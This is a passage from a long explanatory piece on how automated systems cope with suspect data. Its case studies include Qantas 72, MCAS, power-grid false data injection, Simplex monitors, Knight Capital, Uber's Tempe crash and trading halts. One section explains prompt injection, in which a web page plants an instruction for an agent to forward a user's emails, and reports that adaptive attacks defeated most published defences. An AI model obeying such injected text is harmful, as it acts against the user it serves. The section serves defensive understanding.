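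Each unit supplied airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements. For most of these, the computers used the median of the three. They treated the angle of attack differently because of where its sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aeroplane flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. In December 1991, during a test flight of the related A340, the computers rejected a correct reading from sensor 1 because the other two were temporarily wrong.

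Airbus redesigned the rule. In the final version, the computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how quickly the result could change. If either sensor differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than 1 second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

The flaw was in how the computers took a new angle after the 1.2 seconds ended. Airbus considered this the longest the aeroplane could safely rely on a stored angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a fresh value before they could hold another. For that one sample, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting the change.

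Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with the following sequence.

| Time from the first spike | Sensor 1 | Flight computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Jumps to a false value | Hold the last good value, 2.3° |
| Before 1 s | Returns to normal | Keep the unit in use, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 s | A second spike of 50.6° is present | Take the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
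| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Bring the value down only gradually |

Two other safeguards, averaging and a limit on the rate of change, had harmful effects. The computers were designed to switch off their stall protection if the angle they were using went outside the range from −10 to +30 degrees. The raw reading of 50.6 was far outside that range, but averaging brought it down to 26, so the protection stayed on. The limit on the rate of change slowed the return to the correct value after the spike ended.

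At 26 degrees, the aeroplane would have been close to or beyond a stall, so the computers lowered the nose. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees of movement at the tail, and a second function added 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch. The aeroplane lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, after a more complicated series of at least four spikes, it pitched down again and lost about 400 feet.

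Spare computers didn't prevent the second pitch-down. Each computer had two channels that made the same calculation and compared their results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spike affected them differently, and the first computer handed control of the tail to another, which followed the same rule. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against programming mistakes, but both teams worked from the same specification.

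Airbus's safety assessment had found that a false angle could force the nose down in one situation, when two units were wrong at once. The calculated chance of this was below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that single spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few. If so, a second spike exactly 1.2 seconds after the first would be extremely unlikely.

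A unit that keeps producing spikes makes it more likely that the computers will eventually take a false value. Suppose it produces a half-second spike about every ten seconds (invented figures). A spike is then present about 5 percent of the time, so the computers have about a 5 percent chance of taking a false value after each hold of 1.2 seconds. After 20 holds, which takes under four minutes, the chance that they have taken at least one false value is 64 percent. On flight 72, the first pitch-down came two minutes after the unit began to fail.

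Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor combined the measured value of one quantity with the label of another and marked the result as valid. Investigators never found what triggered this. They knew of only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

The ATSB calls the old rule very effective and found no other case in 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had moved an aeroplane. It also judged a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, for example, stall protection activated only after 2 seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected the unit before a spike lasted that long. Airbus has since changed the rule so that false data from any one unit can't affect it.

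### The A320 correction of 2025

Comparing sensors can't catch errors that arise later, inside the computer that uses the data. Such an error may have caused a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark on 30 October 2025 to pitch down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account as copied by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, describes a pitch-down of four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably occurred as control passed between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

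On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can change a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1, and the result may still be a plausible value. To detect this, designers can store an extra bit that records whether the number of ones is odd or even. This reveals a single changed bit but misses two, because the changes cancel out.

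In a notice, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, traces the weakness to a software update. According to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) warns that, in the worst case, a false elevator movement could exceed what the aeroplane's structure can withstand.

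About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. The order came 29 days after the incident, and correcting over 98 percent of the aircraft took about three more days. Because the aircraft shared software, the same fault put thousands of them at risk, but one mild incident could also reveal the danger to all of them.

The solar explanation is doubtful. University of Surrey researchers, quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, found that radiation at that altitude was normal that day. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist there, suggested in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray* that the particle came from outside the solar system. Replacing the vulnerable software makes sense in either case. The computer's role in the incident is also uncertain, since EASA's July 2026 directive still describes its malfunction as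 a "possible contributing factor".

University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) also called the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar" to Qantas flight 72. The similarity is limited, because the false data on the Qantas flight came from a measuring unit and a flawed check failed to stop it, while the suspected fault on the JetBlue flight was in the flight-control computer itself. The ATSB considered whether a particle had struck the Qantas unit but had too little evidence to decide.

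### Errors that someone designs

Unlike a particle that changes a bit at random, an attacker can choose false readings that agree with one another. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) examines this problem in power grids. Grid operators combine readings from many meters to estimate the state of the whole network, then check how well the readings fit that estimate. This check is a prediction test applied to all the meters at once.

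Suppose three identical power lines connect stations A, B and C to one another. In the paper's simplified model, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The meters read 30 from A to B, 20 from B to C and 50 from A to C. If an attacker changes the first reading to 40, the sum becomes 60 while the third reading is still 50, so the test detects the error. But if she also changes the third reading to 60, the readings are consistent again and the test misses the attack.

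In general, the model relates the meter readings $z$ to the unknown state $x$ through a matrix $H$, so that $z = Hx$ plus random errors. Let $\hat{x}$ be the operators' estimate. An attacker who adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any $c$ she likes, shifts the estimate by exactly $c$. The mismatch that the test measures doesn't change:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the mismatch. But the attacker must know $H$ and control enough meters, so the result shows what the test can't detect rather than how likely an attack is.

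One defense is to protect some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba and colleagues, 2010) showed that operators can expose such attacks by securing a well-chosen set of measurements, as many as there are unknowns in the state. The example has two unknowns. If the meters from A to B and from B to C are secure, their readings determine what the third meter should read. If only one of them is secure, the attacker can still change the other two meters together.

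Another defense is to make the attacker's model wrong. In *Topology Perturbation for Detecting Malicious Data Injection* (2012), Morrow and colleagues proposed making small changes to the electrical properties of the lines. Suppose the operators secretly adjust the line from A to C so that it carries only 80 percent as much as before. When the attacker adds 10 to both meters, the third should have risen by only 8. The mismatch of 2 may reveal the attack, unless the meters' random errors are much larger than 2.

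Real grids also don't follow the simplified model exactly, so an attack that relies on it leaves some mismatch, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2011), Teixeira and colleagues tested such attacks on the kind of software that control centres use, and considerable errors still got past the check.

### Unfamiliar pictures

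An engineer can write down which values are impossible for an angle of attack, and a range check will catch them. But a digital picture consists of millions of numbers between 0 and 255, and every combination of them passes a range check. A program trained on examples needs new pictures to resemble the ones it learned from, and nobody can define that resemblance with a list of limits.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the trained program itself. Some flag a picture when the program has low confidence in its answer. Others flag it when the program's internal description of the picture, called its features, is far from those of the training pictures. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measures unfamiliarity. A program trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what separates them, so it may confidently call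 an aeroplane a cat if the picture has some of the traits it uses to recognise cats. A blurred photograph of an ordinary dog can produce low confidence although it shows nothing new. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data don't remove the problem.

Such detectors can still be useful, since many unfamiliar pictures do produce low confidence or unusual features. But the usual tests make them look more practical than they would be in a fast system. Researchers often report how many unfamiliar pictures a detector misses when its threshold lets 95 percent of familiar ones through. At 30 frames a second, a detector with that threshold would raise about 1.5 false alarms every second.

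One improvement is to control false alarms over a whole task instead of a single frame. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu and colleagues recorded robots completing tasks successfully and used those runs to set an alarm threshold that varies over the course of a task. A chosen share of successful runs, such as 95 percent, should then finish without an alarm. This guarantee holds only while successful runs resemble the recorded ones, so it no longer holds if the lighting in the factory changes.

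### Text that an AI agent reads

An AI agent may read a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A range check can't catch it, because the same words, such as "Send the report to this address", are a legitimate instruction when they come from the user and an attack when they come from a web page.

Programmers can often keep instructions and data apart in ordinary software. For example, a database can treat whatever a customer types into a form as a name, even if it looks like a command. But a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, with no reliable boundary between them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), and warns that there may never be a complete fix.

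The other checks in this section also don't work well for language models. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so a program can measure how surprising a text is. This helps detect attacks made of random-looking characters, but it can miss malicious instructions written in fluent language and flag real news, which is often surprising. A vote among copies of the same model adds little, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

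Companies also train separate programs to recognise hostile text. Unlike a random error, an attacker can adapt by rewording her message and trying again. If the filter misses 1 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, she has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The researchers could make many attempts and knew a lot about what they were attacking, so a stranger with a single try would do worse. But if a fixed list of old attacks rarely succeeds against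 a defence, that is poor evidence that the defence is safe.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that doesn't need to recognise hostile text because it limits what that text can do. One model turns the user's request into a program before anything reads the untrusted text. A second model, which can't use any tools, then extracts information from that text. A sentence in an email can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a new step. The system completed 77 percent of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

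The system doesn't check whether the extracted values are true. If a web page gives the wrong date for a meeting, the agent can confirm that the date exists, that it is in the future, and that the person is free that day. A date that is wrong by a week may pass all of these checks, and the only way to catch the error is to compare the date with a source that didn't copy it from the same page.

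## What should a machine do when its information is in doubt?

After a check rejects a reading, the machine must still act in the next cycle, even if it has no better reading to use. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres while it waits a tenth of a second for its next radar reading. Designers therefore give many machines a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour for when the inputs or the main controller can no longer be relied on. Each common fallback is safe only under certain conditions.

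| Fallback | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good value | The true value changes little in the meantime | The value changes quickly, or the gap lasts too long |
| Use a simpler controller with fewer inputs | The remaining inputs are sound and sufficient | One cause has spoiled several inputs, or the missing one was essential |
| Act within tighter limits | Slower or weaker action does less harm | The process is unstable and needs strong corrections |
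| Hand over to a person | Someone is paying attention, understands the problem and has time | She is looking elsewhere, or learns of the problem too late |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | The machine is in flight, or stops in a dangerous place |

A designer can calculate how long an old value stays usable. Suppose a cruise control loses its radar and assumes that the car ahead is keeping its last measured speed. If that car is braking at 8 metres per second squared, the estimated distance is wrong by 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. For the same reason, the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 could hold a stored angle for only 1.2 seconds. A list of bot traits goes out of date more slowly, so Cloudflare's software could probably have used its previous file for hours.

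A drone that loses its satellite position can still use its motion sensors to stay level, although the wind will carry it away. Holding a constant speed is a bad fallback for a cruise control that loses its radar, because the radar kept the car from hitting the one ahead.

Tighter limits work well for a car in fog. If the car can reliably detect obstacles only 40 metres ahead, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it can stop in time from 20 metres per second but not from 30. For the balanced pole described earlier, limiting the motor's push would make things worse, because the motor could no longer correct a large tilt.

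### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for doing this, called the Simplex architecture. It combines two algorithms to keep the safety of one while gaining the features of the other, according to the summary in Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised. The capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Checking a system in this way while it operates is called run-time assurance.

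*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller performs only one fixed manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an unproven controller is driving a car at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared, and needs 75 metres to stop the car. But the monitor can't wait until the lorry is 75 metres away. It checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, and in that time the unproven controller might even accelerate, at up to 3 metres per second squared. The monitor should leave it in control only if

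$$d > v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the lorry, $v$ the car's speed, $\tau$ the total delay of 0.3 seconds, $a$ the possible acceleration and $b$ the braking. The first two terms are the distance the car could cover during the delay, about 9.1 metres. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed, about 79.6 metres. The monitor therefore switches at the first check that finds the lorry less than 88.7 metres away.

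*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method. Designers work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. They then shrink that set by the largest possible change in state in one time step. The monitor switches to the simple controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

### The monitor's own inputs

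A wrong reading can cause errors in the monitor as easily as in the controller. If the measured distance is 10 metres too long, the monitor switches 10 metres too late, and the car hits the lorry at between 5 and 8 metres per second, even if it never accelerated. A speed reading that is 10 percent too low is worse, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The monitor then switches at about 73 metres, and the car hits the lorry at 10 or 11 metres per second.

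If engineers know that the measured distance is never wrong by more than 10 metres, they can have the monitor switch at 98.7 metres. The braking figure of 6 is also an input, though there may be no sensor measuring it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a monitor that still uses 6 would let it hit the lorry at about 15 metres per second. Using 4 in all weathers would be safer, but the simple controller would then take over at about 128 metres even on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) describes this trade-off in current switching rules. Rules worked out in advance take little computation to check, but their guarantees depend on the quality of the mathematics behind them, and they become overcautious when that mathematics allows too small a safe region.

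The monitor also has to decide when to switch back. If it switched as soon as the distance was large enough, the unproven controller could create the same danger again, and the car would alternate between the two controllers. Such switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the simple controller in charge for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle.

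This also requires the monitor and the simple controller to run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, nothing can switch control to the simple controller.

### Simplex for neural networks

A neural network may drive or fly better than a hand-written program, but proving that the network will never give a dangerous command is hard. Simplex doesn't require such a proof. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a monitor repeatedly calculates every position a vehicle could reach in the near future. If any of them overlaps an obstacle, or a position that another vehicle could reach, a safety controller takes over from the network.

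Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify even the backup controller in advance. In their design, a software monitor checks a complete escape path before it permits the next command. If the path is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the command through. If not, the machine follows the last path that passed. The researchers proved that the method is safe and applied it to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but no aircraft collided. As with the lorry, the proof is of little use if the monitor has the wrong positions.

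Some designs try to address this weakness by applying Simplex to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults, so a backup should use a different kind of algorithm or sensor. For example, a neural network might decide whether an object is a cyclist or a bin, while a much simpler program checks only whether the laser scanner has found something solid in the lane. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, lets the safe controller pass limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switching. *Synergistic Simplex* allows more exchange between the two sides. This could prevent more needless stops, but designers must then ensure that the learned side can't pass its mistakes to the safe one.

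### Limits on authority

No monitor detects every error, so designers also use authority limits, which are fixed bounds on how much, how fast or how often a system may act. If a system can do harm at a rate of at most $r$, and it takes a time $T$ to detect the error and stop the system, then

$$\text{harm} \le rT$$

This bound holds whichever input is wrong, so nobody has to predict the fault. But it is only useful if $T$ is short. A limit $C$ on the total gives a second bound that doesn't depend on $T$, so the harm is at most the smaller of $rT$ and $C$.

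The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX limited the rate of its movements but not their total, so on Lion Air flight 610 they could add up to about 26 degrees.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), the new version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aeroplane's data units can detect a broken wire, but only the comparison catches a bent or miscalibrated vane, because the units still label its angle as valid.

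MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises above the threshold, and the total movement can't exceed 2.5 degrees. If a pilot uses the trim switches, MCAS pauses and afterwards can use only what remains of the 2.5 degrees. It can't act again until the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. It also can't act unless the angle crosses the threshold after the flaps are up. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading jumped to 74.5 degrees before the crew retracted the flaps, so this rule alone would probably have kept MCAS inactive. MCAS also stops if the stabiliser moves so far that the pilots could no longer control the aeroplane with the column alone.

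Each change protects against some failures that another does not. The comparison doesn't detect a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high, or two sensors that ice has frozen at the same angle. In either case MCAS might act when it shouldn't, but it could do so only once, and the pilots could hold the nose up.

Switching MCAS off is a good fallback because, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains, the aeroplane can fly without it. MCAS makes the control column feel heavier near a stall, which certification rules require, so Boeing couldn't simply remove it. But if MCAS is off for the rest of one flight, the only effect is a lighter column in conditions the pilot will probably never meet. The alert that announces the loss requires no action from the crew. The FAA also required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable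 failure of the stabiliser system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending orders it had already filled. The main source is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, staff installed a new program on the router's eight servers but missed one. That server still had an old function, called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new program reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting started the new program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

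Power Peg once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and never tested Power Peg again. Without the counter, the router was like a controller with a frozen sensor. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. It made 4 million trades, in 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

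After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in less than one second at a steady pace. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. It worked only if a person looked at a screen, remembered the limit (which the screen didn't show) and acted. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

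An automatic stop at $2 million could have interrupted ordinary trading with a false alarm, because the account also held positions from other sources. Knight accepted that risk in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits. A better limit for the router would have been the size of the customer's order. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have limited the harm to roughly the size of the 212 orders, however long staff took to find the fault.

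Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so its staff looked for the cause while it went on trading. At the average rate, each minute cost about $10 million. They then removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too and made the losses worse. Going back to the previous version of a program is a form of keeping the last good value, and here the previous version was the faulty one. (An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and a later section covers warnings like these.)

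Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading began. Knight restricted that one system and added the test data to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and it still had no way to test whether they were using stale data. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the later case, the first the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on controls for firms with direct market access.

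### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, and an operator was in the driver's seat. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
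|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

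The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

The doubt was about what she was, but her earlier positions didn't depend on how she was classified. A few of them in sequence would have shown her moving towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

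The timeline also shows that the condition for switching to the emergency procedure was met too late. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. She was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, so the car could still have stopped. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, she was about 22 metres away. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, so the emergency procedure could not begin while permitted braking was still enough.

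The procedure then suppressed braking for one second, while the software was to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. But the wait used up 1 of the remaining 1.2 seconds, and the software didn't alert the operator when it began. When the wait ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

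The limit on how quickly braking could increase was probably a larger mistake than the suppression. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within the system's existing limits, would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 29 and 35, because the braking had too little time to build up. With the higher limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20. An authority limit that restrains a machine's response to a false alarm also restrains its response to a real emergency.

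Uber's remaining fallback was the operator. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for not managing the risk that operators would stop paying attention. (The next section but one covers how long people need to take over.)

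Uber had also switched off another fallback, the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations with this system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of how she walked and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

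Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system on and the one-second wait removed. It reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Stopping would have saved the woman in Tempe, but a driverless car in San Francisco caused severe injuries when it moved again after stopping. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it, according to Fortune (2024).

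IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the software had accurately tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified after that collision: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Cruise commissioned the analysis after California suspended its driverless permits.

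Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But pulling over is safe only if the space around and beneath the car is clear, and after the collision the software had lost track of the person it most needed to locate. The car could have stayed where it was without any information about her position.

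## When is it better to slow the decision down?

The Cruise robotaxi had already stopped, so waiting for someone to look beneath it would have done little more than block a lane. Waiting is more dangerous when a car is moving at 30 metres per second. Delay is worthwhile only while the new evidence reduces the expected harm from a mistake by more than the harm the delay causes.

Suppose a mistake costs 1,000 in some unit. If the system acts at once, the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, and each further second of evidence halves it. If delay costs $c$ per second, the expected total cost of acting after $t$ seconds is

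$$C(t) = 1000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-t} + c\,t$$

With delay costing 10 a second, the totals are:

| Wait | Expected cost of a mistake | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 s | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2.8 s | 14.4 | 28 | 42.4 |
| 5 s | 3.1 | 50 | 53.1 |
| 10 s | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 |

The best moment to act is when another instant of waiting would save exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

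$$t^* = \log_2\frac{100\ln 2}{c} \approx \log_2\frac{69.3}{c}$$

which is about 2.8 seconds here. The chance of a mistake is then 1.4 percent. (Wald's sequential test needs an acceptable error rate, and this is one way to choose it.) Waiting saves the most at the very start, about 69 a second, so if delay costs more than that, the system should act at once. If delay costs only 1 a second, the best wait is still just 6.1 seconds.

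The calculation assumes that every error shrinks with time, which is often false. Suppose 4 of the 10 percentage points come from an out-of-date record, and only the other 6 halve each second. Then the best wait falls to about 2.1 seconds. A designer who doesn't know about the record will wait 2.8 seconds, which wastes little time, but she will believe that the remaining risk is 1.4 percent when it is really 4.9 percent. Waiting longer won't remove the difference, but checking a different source might.

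Evidence can also arrive all at once. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1,000 and each second of delay adds 10. If a second source reports after 5 seconds and cuts the risk of error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 51, compared with 100 for acting immediately. If the system stops waiting and acts after 4 seconds, the expected loss is 140, because the delay has added 40 without reducing the risk.

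### Price bands and trading pauses

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges gave each share a price band around a recent reference price, and the share can't trade outside it. This scheme, called Limit Up-Limit Down, is meant for sudden swings like that crash (SEC, 2024). If quotes reach the edge of the band, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If it is still in that state when the time runs out, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction (Moise, 2023).

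The two delays deal with different problems. A momentary shortage of buyers may end within 15 seconds, and trading then carries on without a pause. If the shortage lasts longer, the price may be moving for a good reason, and the five-minute pause gives people time to check. In 2013, the Associated Press and the White House needed only minutes to deny the false report of explosions there.

The evidence is moderately favourable. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large price moves that soon reversed were rarer under the bands than before US shares had such limits. But they compared different periods, and markets may have been calmer in the later one for other reasons. When the exchanges asked to make the scheme permanent, they also cited a study by SEC staff. The study's results depended on the method used, according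 to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

The bands also depend on an input, the reference price. When a share didn't trade in the opening auction, the scheme originally chose a first reference price that caused many unnecessary pauses. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the number of pauses fell by more than 75 percent after the exchanges changed that rule. Most of the earlier pauses had apparently come from a poor reference price rather than trouble in the market.

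A common objection to trading halts is that traders who expect one will rush to sell before it starts, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it is plausible because nobody wants to be stuck with a falling share. In March 2020, all US share trading halted four times. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* reports that researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before these halts, and that prices were steadier and more informative afterwards. This is some evidence against the magnet effect, but it comes from four halts in one month, and the federation represents the exchanges that run the halts.

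### A delay of 350 millionths of a second

Orders sent to IEX, a US share exchange, pass through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. That is long enough for a machine to replace an old price with a new one, but too short for a person to think.

Many orders on IEX have prices that follow the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices change, a very fast trader might try to buy from IEX at the old price before IEX updates it. Price data from other exchanges reach IEX without going through the coil, so IEX can update its prices while the trader's order is still on its way. The delay would protect nobody if it applied to those data too. In London, the most common races to trade on old prices lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so a delay of 350 microseconds leaves a comfortable margin.

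The SEC (2016) approved IEX as a national exchange and ruled that other markets must honour its prices despite its small delay. SEC staff set the limit for such delays at one millisecond, reasoning that traders already face longer delays from distance and equipment, according to Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, notes that nobody can pay to avoid the coil that creates the delay, and that IEX's own data feed to customers also passes through it.

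A Cato Institute article criticised the approval as a special favour and pointed to evidence that fast traders improve markets. If the delay drives those traders away, ordinary investors might find fewer people to trade with. According to the SEC (2017), a rival exchange proposed the same 350-microsecond delay in 2017, using software instead of a coil, and said it wanted to compete with IEX. This suggests that the delay attracted customers, but not that it gave them better prices.

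### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges handle orders in batches rather than one at a time. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price.

Suppose someone is offering a share at $100 when news makes it worth $101. In continuous trading, the first buyer makes a dollar, even if she is only 10 microseconds ahead of the next. With an auction every tenth of a second, her lead matters only if the news comes in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise the seller has time to withdraw the offer, and if he doesn't, several buyers who have all seen the news bid the price up towards $101.

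Millisecond data from exchanges support part of the argument. An earlier version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), shows that prices that normally move together stop doing so over very short times, and that these gaps keep creating profits for whoever is fastest. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that batches would leave more orders waiting in the market and so make very small flash crashes less likely. But their data show problems with continuous trading, not how a large market would behave with batches. Exchanges may also be reluctant to try batches because they make money from selling data and speed, a point Budish discusses in a talk described by the investment firm a16z crypto.

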